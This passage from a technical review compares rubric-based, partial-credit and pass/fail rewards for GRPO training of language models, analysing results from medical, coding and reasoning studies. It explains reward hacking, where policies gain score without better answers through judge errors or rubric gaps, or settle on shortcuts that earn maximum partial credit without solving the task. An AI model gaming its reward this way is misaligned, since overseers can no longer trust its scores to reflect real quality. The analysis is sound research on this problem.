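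where $M_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of criteria. For the seven weights of the bicarbonate rubric it is 6.4, so the noise in the reward has only 39% of the standard deviation of the noise in one verdict. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, however, the weighted sum did worse than the single grade. The judge may have made the same kind of error on several criteria at once, which averaging does not remove. The hand-set weights may also have been at fault, as Gunjal and colleagues warn that fixed weights can be brittle.

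A smaller experiment by Gunjal and colleagues helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of a reference answer. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. For all four policies in the table, the reward was a single grade from 1 to 10. In the rubric column, they gave the reference answer to the model that wrote the rubric, but gave the judge only the rubric.

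| | Grade without a rubric | Grade with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 23.9% | 32.0% |
| With a reference answer | 31.7% | 35.9% |

The rubric added 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 points with one. Supervised fine-tuning on the expert answers reached 20.4%. The rubric's benefit depended little on how capable the model that wrote it was. Rubrics that Qwen-7B-Instruct wrote without reference answers led to a score of 31.9%, compared with 34.2% for rubrics by GPT-4o.

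Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric variant significantly surpassed the grade based on a reference answer, but the difference in their table is only 0.3 points. They also appear to report the same configuration in two tables, at 35.9% in one and 37.2% in the other, so a gap of about a point could come from chance in training. The gap between human-written rubrics, at 34.8%, and the best synthetic ones is about that size. Across policies trained with four different judges, the advantage of a rubric ranged from 0.1 points with Qwen-14B-Instruct to 4.7 with Qwen-7B-Instruct.

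An ablation by Gunjal and colleagues comes closer to testing partial credit. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%. Removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. The judge still gave a grade from 1 to 10 in every case, so even the shortest rubric did not produce a pass/fail reward.

### The heart-medicine study

In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) designed their rewards to avoid no-contrast groups. They selected the heart-related questions from Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset and used half to teach Qwen3-14B-Base the answer format through supervised fine-tuning. They then trained the model on the other half with GRPO for 1,000 steps, using one prompt and six answers per step. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judged each criterion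 in a separate call.

They proposed two rewards. Let $s$ be the share of the available positive points that an answer earns, $\rho$ the share of the negative points that it incurs, and $n$ the number of criteria. The complexity reward is

$$r=20\,\max(0,\ s-0.5\rho)^{1.2}\left(1+0.2\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 26}\right)$$

The last factor is a bonus for prompts with longer rubrics. The hybrid reward is $\max(0,\ 15s-4.5\rho)$, plus 5 points if the answer meets every positive criterion and makes no errors. Ahmadi and colleagues also trained policies with Gunjal and colleagues' weighted sum and rubric-informed grade, and with a reward they call "neural".

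The test used 500 heart-related questions from HealthBench. The table gives each policy's accuracy, the $p$-value for its difference from the base model, and its average answer time.

| Reward during GRPO | Accuracy | $p$-value | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 0.362 | – | 5.4 s |
| Neural | – | 0.38 | 6.2 s |
| Weighted sum | 0.396 | 0.097 | 6.2 s |
| Rubric-informed grade | 0.412 | 0.017 | 6.2 s |
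| Hybrid | 0.498 | below 0.0001 | 9.7 s |
| Complexity | 0.502 | below 0.0001 | 9.9 s |

The policy trained with the complexity reward answered 70 more of the 500 questions correctly than the base model, and its accuracy was close to the 0.508 of GPT-OSS-120B itself. Ahmadi and colleagues also report that F1 rose from 0.532 to 0.668, but this is not additional evidence, because F1 can be computed from accuracy alone. In every row of their results, F1 equals $2a/(1+a)$, where $a$ is the accuracy, as happens when precision is 1 and recall equals accuracy.

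#### The missing binary run

Ahmadi and colleagues argue that GRPO cannot cope with sparse binary rewards, but they did not train a model with one. They took 6,000 answers from GRPO training and calculated their rewards under all-or-nothing scoring. Only 21 answers (0.35%) would have earned a reward. Those answers can belong to at most 21 of the 1,000 groups, so in at least 979 groups every answer would have received the same reward. Because each step used one prompt, the model would have learned nothing from the reward in at least 979 of the 1,000 steps.

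A stall is therefore a reasonable prediction for that pass/fail rule, but a more lenient pass mark could have given a different result. The supplement includes a "threshold-linear" reward that was non-zero for 10% of the same answers. If a binary reward had passed that 10% and every prompt had been equally hard, about 47% of groups of six would have had contrast.

The instructions to the judge may also have made passes rarer. They present each criterion as the "correct answer", and the judge has to extract an exact final answer from the response and check whether the two match. This wording suits questions with one short answer. A judge that followed it strictly could reject a response that gave the required advice in the middle of a longer explanation. Even with partial credit, 37.8% of the answers scored zero.

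#### Does more contrast explain the gains?

The three less successful rewards also gave partial credit, so partial credit alone can't explain why the hybrid and complexity rewards did so much better. The neural reward, the clearest counterexample, was non-zero for all 6,000 answers and had a correlation of 0.95 with the underlying rubric score, yet the policy trained with it was not significantly better than the base model.

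Ahmadi and colleagues attribute the gap partly to rubric size. They argue that meeting 17 of 18 criteria is a greater achievement than a perfect score on five, and that the bonus for longer rubrics makes the policy learn more from demanding prompts. But all six answers in a group are scored on the same rubric and get the same bonus factor, so it cancels under the normalization the paper specifies. The factor of 20 cancels too. The results are consistent with this, since the hybrid reward has no such bonus and performed equally well ($p=0.93$).

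The exponent of 1.2 changes the advantages only slightly. For the four travel plans, the advantages go from 1.15, 0.23, 0.23 and −1.61 to 1.19, 0.19, 0.19 and −1.58.

The rewards differ more in how they treat pitfalls. If a rubric has one pitfall, making that mistake lowers a score between 0 and 1 by 0.5 in the complexity reward, before the exponent, and by 0.3 in the main part of the hybrid reward. In the weighted sum for the bicarbonate question, it lowers the score by 0.17. The weighted-sum run may also have had a more basic problem. Its pitfall weight of +0.9 makes sense only if pitfalls are reworded positively, as Gunjal and colleagues did in training, and Ahmadi and colleagues do not mention doing this. Without the rewording, the policy would have received a higher reward for making mistakes.

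Answer length is another possible explanation. The two best policies took about 60% longer to answer than the other three trained policies. For all five, the 95th percentile of response time was about 13 seconds, which probably corresponds to the limit of 1,024 tokens. At that speed, the two best policies averaged roughly 770 to 780 tokens and the others about 490. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that shorter answers are less likely to cover every criterion. It remains unexplained why only these two rewards led to longer answers. Only one run is reported per reward, so chance in training could have contributed. The $p$-values account for the choice of test questions but not for differences between training runs.

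#### What the gain over the base model includes

It is unclear whether the 14-point gain comes from GRPO alone. The main text attributes it to the full pipeline, including supervised fine-tuning, but a table in the supplement lists the "base" model as already fine-tuned. This ambiguity does not affect comparisons between the GRPO policies, because they all started from the same fine-tuned model.

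GPT-OSS-120B judged the answers in both training and testing. A practising clinician, who was also a co-author, provided the only check outside the automated scores by reviewing 56 answers from the policy trained with the complexity reward. The clinician found 34 acceptable and labelled only one "unsafe", but eight could have caused serious or life-threatening harm if someone had acted on them without further medical input. The clinician did not rate answers from the base model or the other policies, so the review cannot show whether training improved the answers.

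### Splitting the same checks into criteria

*Rubric as Reward*, a study of logical reasoning, tests more directly whether the structure of a reward matters. It trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO under five reward conditions. Software could check three of the full rubric's five criteria: whether the answer was correct, whether each step was valid according to the theorem prover Z3, and whether the format was right. The other two, use of the premises and completeness of the reasoning, needed judgment.

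The best condition, which used the checkable criteria, solved 86 of 166 hard problems (51.8%), compared with 75 for the baseline, a gain of 6.6 points. If the samples are independent, the difference between the two accuracies has a standard error of about 5.5 points. The policies answered the same problems, so a paired test could be more sensitive, but 11 problems is still a small margin.

The study also found that separate criteria worked better than a single composite of the same checks. The two conditions must have combined the checks in another way, such as with different weights, or normalized them separately, because GRPO computes identical advantages when the criteria add up to the same number as the composite.

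Training improved performance on the checkable criteria but worsened it on the ones that needed judgment. Conditions with nearly the same accuracy differed considerably in these other qualities, so a comparison based on accuracy alone would have missed the differences.

*Logic-Verified GRPO* trained the same model on problems from the same two datasets and used Z3 to give proportional credit for each valid step. Both of its GRPO variants gained 8 to 10 points of accuracy over the baseline, so they differed by about two points at most. The model trained with the graded step reward had markedly better epistemic calibration, meaning its certainty better matched what it could establish. In logic, grading seems to have affected how the model reasoned more than how often it was right.

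### Rubric training against the untrained model

Bhattarai and colleagues ran the largest experiment, but they did not compare the rubric reward with a pass/fail reward or an overall grade. They used GPT-OSS-120B to write about 100,000 questions from scientific and technical documents, each with a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 70% of the questions, sampling 32 answers per prompt. GPT-OSS-20B judged the answers with access to the source passage, which the model being trained did not see.

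| Measure | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric score on held-out questions | 26.1% | 71.7% |
| GSM8K | 84.53% | 85.44% |
| MATH | 50.06% | 52.88% |
| GPQA Main | 25.22% | 33.93% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.24% | 32.32% |

Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers from the same documents raised the rubric score to 41.8%, much lower than GRPO's score. However, the same judge had supplied GRPO's training reward, and Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that the held-out score cannot rule out that the policy just learned to score well with that judge.

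Gains on the four benchmarks, which do not depend on the judge, average 5.1 points instead of 45.6. The GSM8K gain is 12 more correct answers out of 1,319 problems. The GPQA gains are larger but harder to interpret, because the untrained model scored no better than random guessing on the four-option questions. Training may have improved its scientific reasoning, but it may also have taught the model to commit to an answer in a form the scoring script could read. The two GPQA results also overlap, because the Main set of 448 questions includes all 198 Diamond questions. Bhattarai and colleagues note that the benchmark gains come from a single training run.

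Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report a much smaller run in their paper on *Autorubric*, a software framework for rubric-based evaluation. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 80% of a set of 402 prompts from *AdvancedIF*, which had an average of 7.4 expert-written criteria each. Gemini-3-Flash judged the answers, and the reward was the normalized rubric score. On the 81 validation prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. Unlike the best policies in the heart-medicine study, this one came to write shorter answers to these prompts, by a third on average.

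Rao and Callison-Burch measured ten checkpoints on those 81 prompts and reported the best one, which inflates the gain. Their effect size implies a standard error of about 0.017 for the difference. If training had changed nothing and the ten measurements were independent, the best checkpoint would still show a gain of about 0.026 on average. Successive checkpoints of one run resemble each other, so the true inflation is probably smaller, but it could account for a good part of the reported 0.039.

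The checks outside the original scoring were positive but inconclusive. When Rao and Callison-Burch generated new answers and had GPT-5.4-mini judge them, the gain was 0.023 ($p=0.24$). On IFEval, where programs check whether a model follows instructions, scores improved or held steady on eight of nine instruction types, but the overall change was not significant ($p=0.28$).

*AdvancedIF* had used all-or-nothing scoring to train on the same kind of task. Its pipeline raised the score of Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model from Meta, by 6.7 points on the *AdvancedIF* benchmark, which uses the same scoring. A rubric can therefore help train a better model even when the reward gives no partial credit. The models, judges and training sets differ too much to compare this gain with Rao and Callison-Burch's.

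The starting success rate helps explain why a binary reward may work for these prompts but not for the heart questions. Before training, Rao and Callison-Burch's model met every criterion on 26% of the validation prompts. At that rate, up to 91% of groups of eight responses would contain both passes and failures under all-or-nothing scoring, compared with at most 2.1% of groups in the heart-medicine study. Their setup would have suited a direct test of partial credit, which would have been inexpensive because the judge calls for all 50 training steps cost about $12.

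## When is partial credit no better than pass/fail, or worse?

Programming problems allow a direct comparison between partial credit and pass/fail, which is rare for open-ended tasks. The same unit tests can produce a pass/fail reward (1 if the program passes every test) or a graded one (the share of tests it passes), so two training runs can differ only in whether they give partial credit. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* and found no reliable benefit from the graded reward.

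The experiments used 3,521 competition-style problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset for training and 403 others for testing. Each run lasted 768 steps, with 64 problems per step, 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. The experiments used both GRPO and RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

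| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, share of tests | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

On the main model, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, the graded reward was clearly ahead early in GRPO training, but the binary reward caught up. The early lead was much smaller under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the differences between partly correct programs while few programs fully pass.

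Most of the pass@1 differences are too small to mean anything. On pass@16, the graded reward is 1.7 to 2.3 points behind the binary reward in all four comparisons, but these share the same test problems, so they are not four independent confirmations. On the main model, 15 test problems were solved only by the binary run and 8 only by the graded run, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 21% of the time. The safest reading is that partial credit made little difference to the final model. For 97% of the training problems, either both runs could solve the problem or neither could.

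Two refinements did no better. Giving harder tests more weight led to 40.4% pass@1 and 55.3% pass@16. Switching from the graded reward to the binary reward after 256 steps led to 40.6% and 57.8%, almost exactly the same as using the binary reward throughout.

### The gradient probe

The graded reward did provide more contrast. Among groups with any difference in reward, 77.5% had at least three distinct scores, and 47.2% of the answers in those groups scored strictly between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues therefore examined the direction of the updates.

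They took an early checkpoint from a graded run and looked at problems for which none of the 16 rollouts passed every test. A binary reward teaches nothing there, so partial credit has its best chance to help. For 392 of these problems they obtained a fully correct program, $y^*$, from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. They then applied one small GRPO update from the 16 failed programs and measured how much more probable $y^*$ had become:

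$$\Delta=\log\pi_{\theta'}(y^*|x)-\log\pi_\theta(y^*|x),\qquad \theta'=\theta+\eta\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i|x)$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. For most problems, $\Delta$ was close to zero, so the update barely moved the policy towards the correct program.

Let $k_i$ be the inner product of the gradients for answer $i$ and for $y^*$, which measures how much making one more probable also makes the other more probable. To a first approximation, $\Delta=\eta\sum_i A_ik_i$. GRPO's advantages add up to zero, so $\Delta$ is approximately $\eta G$ times the covariance between $A_i$ and $k_i$. A value near zero therefore means that the programs that passed more tests were hardly more useful for learning the correct solution than those that passed fewer.

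As a control, Li and colleagues added a rewritten version of the correct program to each group, and $\Delta$ became noticeably more positive under either reward. This confirms that the probe can detect progress, but the added program is a close variant of the one whose probability they measured, so the contrast looks larger than it would be in training. The probe can also miss progress, because a problem can have many correct solutions and an update could make a different one more probable without changing the probability of $y^*$.

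Partial-credit scores can mislead, as on a problem that asks for a grid in which each entry is the product of all the other entries, modulo 12345. One rollout divided very large integers and passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another was closer to a correct solution but had a logical error and passed fewer tests. The update encouraged the first program, which would need a new algorithm, and discouraged the second, which needed only a small repair.

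To find out how common this is, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the correct one. They counted a failed program as harmful if it used a different algorithm, an overfitted heuristic or an inefficient method, and as helpful if it was a near miss. In 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one. When they changed the instructions or used GPT-5.4 as the judge, the figure fell to as little as 21.5%.

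Even the lower figure is weaker evidence about the quality of the score than it seems, because a group of 16 offers many chances for a mistake. Suppose a group has five helpful and five harmful programs, and the score puts each on the correct side of the average 80% of the time, independently. About 45% of such groups would still show the conflict. A more direct measure is how often the best-scoring harmful program beat the best-scoring helpful one, which was in 36.5% of the problems that had both kinds, and in 29% to 37% with the other judges and instructions. The share of tests passed therefore seems to contain only a little information about progress.

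Gradient tests are also an imperfect guide to the results of training. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a reward that, like VinePPO, credits the individual steps of a mathematical solution by sampling continuations. The part of its update that no whole-answer score could produce pointed in nearly the same direction as an independent estimate of the best direction for accuracy, with an average cosine of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect match). Yet a model trained with a large weight on this reward ended 12.4 points below ordinary GRPO. Li and colleagues' probe therefore offers a plausible reason for their result but can't establish it on its own.

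Singh and colleagues also measured how much compute this kind of credit takes. With a smaller learning rate, the step-level reward was 1.5 points ahead of ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates. But the continuations used 91% of all generated tokens, so the same token budget allowed only 50 updates instead of 584, and the model finished 14.3 points behind. At equal training time it was 7.8 points behind. These figures don't apply directly to the share of tests passed, which takes almost no extra compute once the tests have run, or to a rubric judge, which doesn't generate continuations. They do show that comparing rewards after an equal number of updates can favour the one that uses more compute per update.

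### A method that never passes can earn more

Partial credit can change which behaviour has the highest expected reward. Suppose a policy has two ways to approach a programming problem. Method A is a shortcut that always passes 84% of the tests. Method B uses the right algorithm but is easy to get wrong. Half the time it passes every test, and otherwise it passes 20% of them.

Under the binary reward, A earns 0 on average and B earns 0.5. Under the graded reward, A earns 0.84 and B earns $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.2=0.60$. A policy that maximizes the graded reward will therefore use A and never solve the problem. With these partial scores, B would have to pass more than 80% of the time to earn more than A.

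The same reversal occurs in the advantages. The table shows a group of eight answers, four from each method, in which B's results were exactly as expected.

| Answers | Graded reward | Advantage | Binary reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four from method A | 0.84 | +0.39 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Two from method B, correct | 1 | +0.91 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Two from method B, with a bug | 0.20 | −1.69 | 0 | −0.58 |

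A correct program still has the highest advantage under the graded reward. But B's four answers have an average advantage of −0.39 and A's have +0.39, so the update favours A unless the policy can learn to produce B's correct programs without its buggy ones. GRPO's normalization weakens this preference when most answers in the group come from A. With seven answers from A and one from B, B's advantage is +2.65 or −2.65 with equal probability, although its reward is only 0.16 above A's when the program is correct and 0.64 below when it is buggy.

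A developer can reduce the risk by multiplying every failing score by a constant $c$ below 1, which makes partial credit worth less than a pass. A then earns $0.84c$ and B earns $0.5+0.1c$, so B earns more whenever $c$ is below about 0.68. But no single value of $c$ works for every problem. If B passed once in 100 attempts and otherwise scored 0, $c$ would have to be below about 0.012.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

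Reinforcement learning researchers studied this problem long before language models. Adding intermediate rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping, and *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows when it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The method assigns each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. For a language model, a state is the prompt and the part of the answer written so far. If later rewards aren't discounted, each step from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ earns an extra reward of $\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$.

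Over a whole answer, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If every finished answer has a potential of 0, the shaping rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the prompt. The total reward of every answer to that prompt shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without knowledge of the environment, no other form of shaping reward can guarantee that the best policy stays the best.

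Rewarding the share of tests passed breaks the rule because the credit remains when the answer is finished. Under the safe version, method A could earn 0.84 while its program was incomplete but would lose that credit at the end.

Safe shaping can't create a learning signal for a no-contrast group in ordinary GRPO, which uses only the total reward of each answer. It adds the same constant to every answer to a prompt, and GRPO removes that constant when it subtracts the mean, so a group of eight failures would still have advantages of zero. Any whole-answer score that separates failures from one another therefore falls outside the theorem's general guarantee and depends on having good criteria.

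Methods that credit each step separately can keep part of the benefit. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) rewards each step with its own quality score minus the next step's. The later steps' scores cancel when these rewards are added up, so the return from any step but the last is that step's weighted quality score plus the reward for a correct final answer. A policy can't earn more reward by adding steps, but the remaining quality score can still influence which step it prefers.

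Another safeguard is to prevent the graded term from reducing a correct answer's reward. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) does this by giving a bonus to correct answers that score above average on a measure of alignment and setting any negative bonus to zero. However, a correct answer can still have a negative advantage. If GRPO compares four correct answers with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 1.5, the three without the bonus fall below the mean and become less probable.

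### Rewarding the least bad failure

GRPO can reinforce a wrong answer because the others in its group are worse, as with the three bicarbonate answers that recommended the full 780 mEq. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, argue that an answer known to be wrong should never have a positive advantage, and they change the baseline to prevent it:

$$b=\max\big(R_{\min},\ \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)\big),\qquad A_i=r_i-b$$

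$R_{\min}$ is the lowest reward that counts as correct. While a group's average reward is below $R_{\min}$, every failure has a negative advantage. Once the average rises above it, the method behaves like GRPO and scores correct answers relative to one another.

Garg and colleagues tested CoRPO by training Qwen3-8B to judge pairs of solutions, one correct and one incorrect. The model rates each solution −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the reward depends on the difference between the ratings. The reward is 1 or 0.5 if the correct solution is rated higher, and −1 or −2 otherwise. In one example, a judgment that favoured the wrong solution received −1 in a group whose average reward was −1.125. Its advantage was +0.125 under GRPO, which subtracts the group average, and −1 under CoRPO with a threshold of 0. In one batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of the rollouts were failures with a positive advantage.

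| Training data | Test data | GRPO, average accuracy | CoRPO, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Code | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Mathematics | Code | 47.0% | 47.2% |

CoRPO was about 1.5 points worse on the kind of problem it trained on and 0.2 to 1.5 points better on the other kind. Garg and colleagues emphasize the transfer from code to mathematics, where pass@16 rose from 88.8% to 90.1%. The mathematics test had only 157 examples, so this is a difference of two examples. Pass@16 is also a weak measure when there are only two solutions to choose between, because 16 varied guesses would nearly always include a correct one.

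Despite the change in sign, CoRPO's average update points in the same direction as that of GRPO without division by the standard deviation, provided a group's mean is always below the threshold. CoRPO's baseline is then a constant, like the fixed reference that Nie and colleagues used, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the average policy gradient. The two methods can still behave differently, because individual updates differ and CoRPO mostly lowers the probability of sampled answers early in training, which may preserve more variety.

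The method also can't correct a score that ranks behaviours wrongly. With a threshold of 1 for the two programming methods, A's advantage is always −0.16. B's is 0 when it passes and −0.80 when it fails, averaging −0.40. Both A and B lose probability in the sampled updates, but B loses more. The 0.24 gap between their average advantages equals the gap between their graded rewards.

### All the criteria or a share of them

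*AdvancedIF* provides the closest test of partial credit on open-ended text. Its prompts combine many instructions about content, tone, format and length. Training with an all-or-nothing reward produced a score of 58.1, compared with 53.6 when the reward was the fraction of criteria met and 55.7 with a hybrid of the two. If 58.1 is the score used to calculate the 6.7-point gain that the paper reports for its training pipeline, the model started at about 51.4, and the fractional reward achieved only about a third of that gain.

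The benchmark also uses all-or-nothing scoring, so only the all-or-nothing run was trained on the measure used to test it. The comparison is fair if users need every instruction followed, but it doesn't show which model is better for someone who values a response that follows nine instructions out of ten. Because the starting score was high, the all-or-nothing reward also had plenty of passing responses to reinforce.

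Partial credit may help with this measure as well, as Rao and Callison-Burch's run suggests, but they had no all-or-nothing run for comparison.

*Physics-R1* (2026), which trains models on physics problems with images, also recommends a binary reward over a graded one with five components. It argues that extra terms dilute the signal from correctness. If extra credit varies evenly between 0 and $\Delta$, regardless of whether the answer is correct, it adds $\Delta^2/12$ to the variance of the rewards, so the average advantage of a correct answer falls to about

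$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)+\Delta^2/12}}$$

In *Physics-R1*, $\Delta$ is 0.45. The advantage falls from 1.00 to 0.97 at a success probability of 0.5 and from 3.00 to 2.75 at 0.1, so the dilution is slight on the moderately difficult problems for which the paper recommends the binary reward. At 0.01 the drop is severe, from 9.95 to 6.05, but most groups contain no correct answer, and a binary reward would provide no learning signal from those groups.

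### Partial credit as a warm-up

Partial credit can be useful for a while even if it is the wrong final objective. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL Grokking Recipe* with DELTA, a set of artificial programming problems. In one family of problems, the model uses an invented language to program a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. For example, the program might have to accept every tape containing a certain sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these problems in 128 attempts at each.

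Sun and colleagues trained a model on 742 problems, with 48 problems per step and 16 rollouts each. With the binary reward alone, the model learned nothing. When the reward was the share of tests passed, the score rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. They then continued training from a checkpoint of that second run, using the binary reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of the programs passed. The pass rate then rose abruptly, and the final model solved the whole family of problems.

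The graded stage needed to produce only a few passing programs. Each step generated 768 programs, so a success rate of 0.01% would yield a pass about every 13 steps. After the switch to pass/fail rewards, partly correct programs no longer received any reward, so the updates reinforced only the rare full solutions. Sun and colleagues also found that a warm-up helps when the starting success rate is small but not zero.

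Li and colleagues' two-stage run followed nearly the same recipe and gained nothing, most likely because their models could already solve many of the problems. The main model solved about 77% of the training problems at least once in its binary and graded runs, so it could learn from the binary reward from the start. DELTA's problems also share one underlying strategy, so a solution to one can help with hundreds of others. A solution is less likely to carry over in this way in a mixed collection of competition problems.

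### Milestones on a single problem

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) report the largest benefit from partial credit in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one AIME 2025 problem, which asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2-xy-6y^2=0$. The binary reward was 1 for the correct answer, 117, and 0 for any other.

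For the graded reward, a judge checked the solution for five milestones, from setting up the algebra to subtracting the pair (0, 0) that two cases share. These earned 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, or 0.60 in total, and the correct answer earned 1. An answer of 118, which results from forgetting to subtract the shared pair, earned 0.60. Clay and colleagues made later milestones worth more because a policy could learn to stop after three steps if all milestones earned equal credit. They also deducted 0.3 for repetitive reasoning that didn't reach the answer and 0.5 for a missing final answer box.

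In a second task, the model had to produce an exact movie quotation. The graded reward was based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the output into the quotation.

| Task and model | Before training | After binary reward | After graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Quotation, Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% | above 98% |
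| Quotation, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Quotation, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Quotation, Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The AIME result is dramatic but narrow, because the team trained and tested the model on the same problem and wrote the milestones knowing the full solution and its most common near miss. The result shows that a well-designed graded reward can lead a policy to an answer it rarely found before, but it doesn't show that the policy became better at mathematics.

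Qwen2-7B produced the quotation often enough at the start that the binary reward worked as well as the graded one. Qwen3-8B never produced it, and a graded reward based on edit distance didn't help. In models that Clay and colleagues had first taught the quotation, the graded reward led to fewer exact matches than the binary one. The quotation has 68 characters, so an output with one wrong letter scores 0.985, and correcting that letter adds only 0.015.

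Before reinforcement learning, Clay and colleagues also trained a version of the AIME model to avoid the correct answer. Under the graded reward, its average score rose to about 0.6 while its success rate stayed at zero. They interpret this as the model relearning the intermediate steps. A score of 0.6 is also the most an answer can earn without reaching 117, so the policy had settled at the same point as method A, with the maximum partial credit but no solution.

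### Finer scores are not always better

Partial credit worked better with fewer levels in an experiment by Garg and colleagues. They first had their model rate solutions from 0 to 10, then switched to the four-level scale. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 56% on the training domain and from 50% to 53% on the other domain. The switch changed both the ratings the model could give and the rewards computed from them, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the rewards.

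*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) finds that learned reward models often give different scores to equally good answers, so the policy learns from meaningless differences. Rounding the scores to a few levels reduces this problem while keeping most of the reward model's ability to tell good answers from bad ones. Rubric scores can have the same problem when a rubric has many minor criteria.

### Where partial credit helped, and what carries over to prose

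In the cases where partial credit clearly helped, such as DELTA's factory programs and the smaller models learning the quotation, the policy almost never passed under the binary rule. Where the policy already passed fairly often, as in *AdvancedIF* and most of Li and colleagues' problems, the binary reward did as well or better. Verma similarly advises, from practice, that a binary reward is enough when the task is truly pass/fail and groups already contain both passes and failures.

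Even when the success rate is low, partial credit helps only if the partial score rises along a path that leads to a full solution. The AIME milestones did this by design. Edit distance did it only for models that already sometimes produced the quotation. The share of tests passed did it poorly for competition problems, where a slow or incomplete method can pass most tests. Verma describes a search agent whose graded reward, based on word overlap with the correct answer, restored the contrast but led to pointless tool calls and then collapse. Bansal and colleagues' query rewriter also had contrast, from a continuous retrieval reward, but it only matched the results of searching with the original question.

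The results for code depend on near misses having little value, which is not true of much prose. A program that fails one test in ten is usually wrong and of little use to the user, but a medical answer that meets nine criteria out of ten may be very useful. In Ahmadi and colleagues' heart-medicine data, all-or-nothing scoring gave 0 to answers with rubric scores of 0.92, 0.89 and 0.88. If those scores reflect what patients and doctors need, then a policy that always earns 0.84 is better than one that alternates between 1 and 0.2. Partial credit ranks the two policies in that order and pass/fail reverses it, so partial credit is the right choice for such prose even though the same ranking is harmful for code.

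The argument for partial credit fails when failing one criterion ruins the answer, as with a wrong dose or an invented fact. A reward equal to the share of true statements does especially little to discourage invented facts. An answer with four true statements and one false one scores 0.80. Adding nine trivial truths raises the score to 13/14, or 0.93, without removing the false statement. A rule that fails any answer containing a false statement scores both versions 0.

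Judging errors affect pass/fail rewards more than partial credit, because a single error can fail a perfect answer. Unit tests give the same verdict every time, apart from timeouts, but a judge makes mistakes. If a judge correctly recognizes a met criterion 95% of the time, with independent errors, a perfect answer passes a rubric of seven criteria 70% of the time and a rubric of twenty only 36% of the time. With partial credit, its average score is 0.95 in both cases. *AdvancedIF* reduced this problem by training its own judge on human verdicts, so its result may not hold for a long rubric with an off-the-shelf judge.

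## Can a model raise its rubric score without answering better?

A judge can also credit an answer for a criterion it doesn't meet, and reinforcement learning then makes similar answers more common. The training score rises while the quality it was meant to measure stays flat or falls, which researchers call reward hacking.

A model can raise its score without answering better for two reasons. First, the judge can make mistakes. For example, it might pass an answer to the bicarbonate question on the criterion that requires a justification, even though the answer recommends 150 mEq without saying why. A more accurate judge would fix this. Second, the rubric can omit something important. An answer could meet all seven criteria, then give a dangerous dose of a second drug, and still earn full marks from a perfect judge because no criterion covers that drug.

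### When the judge is wrong

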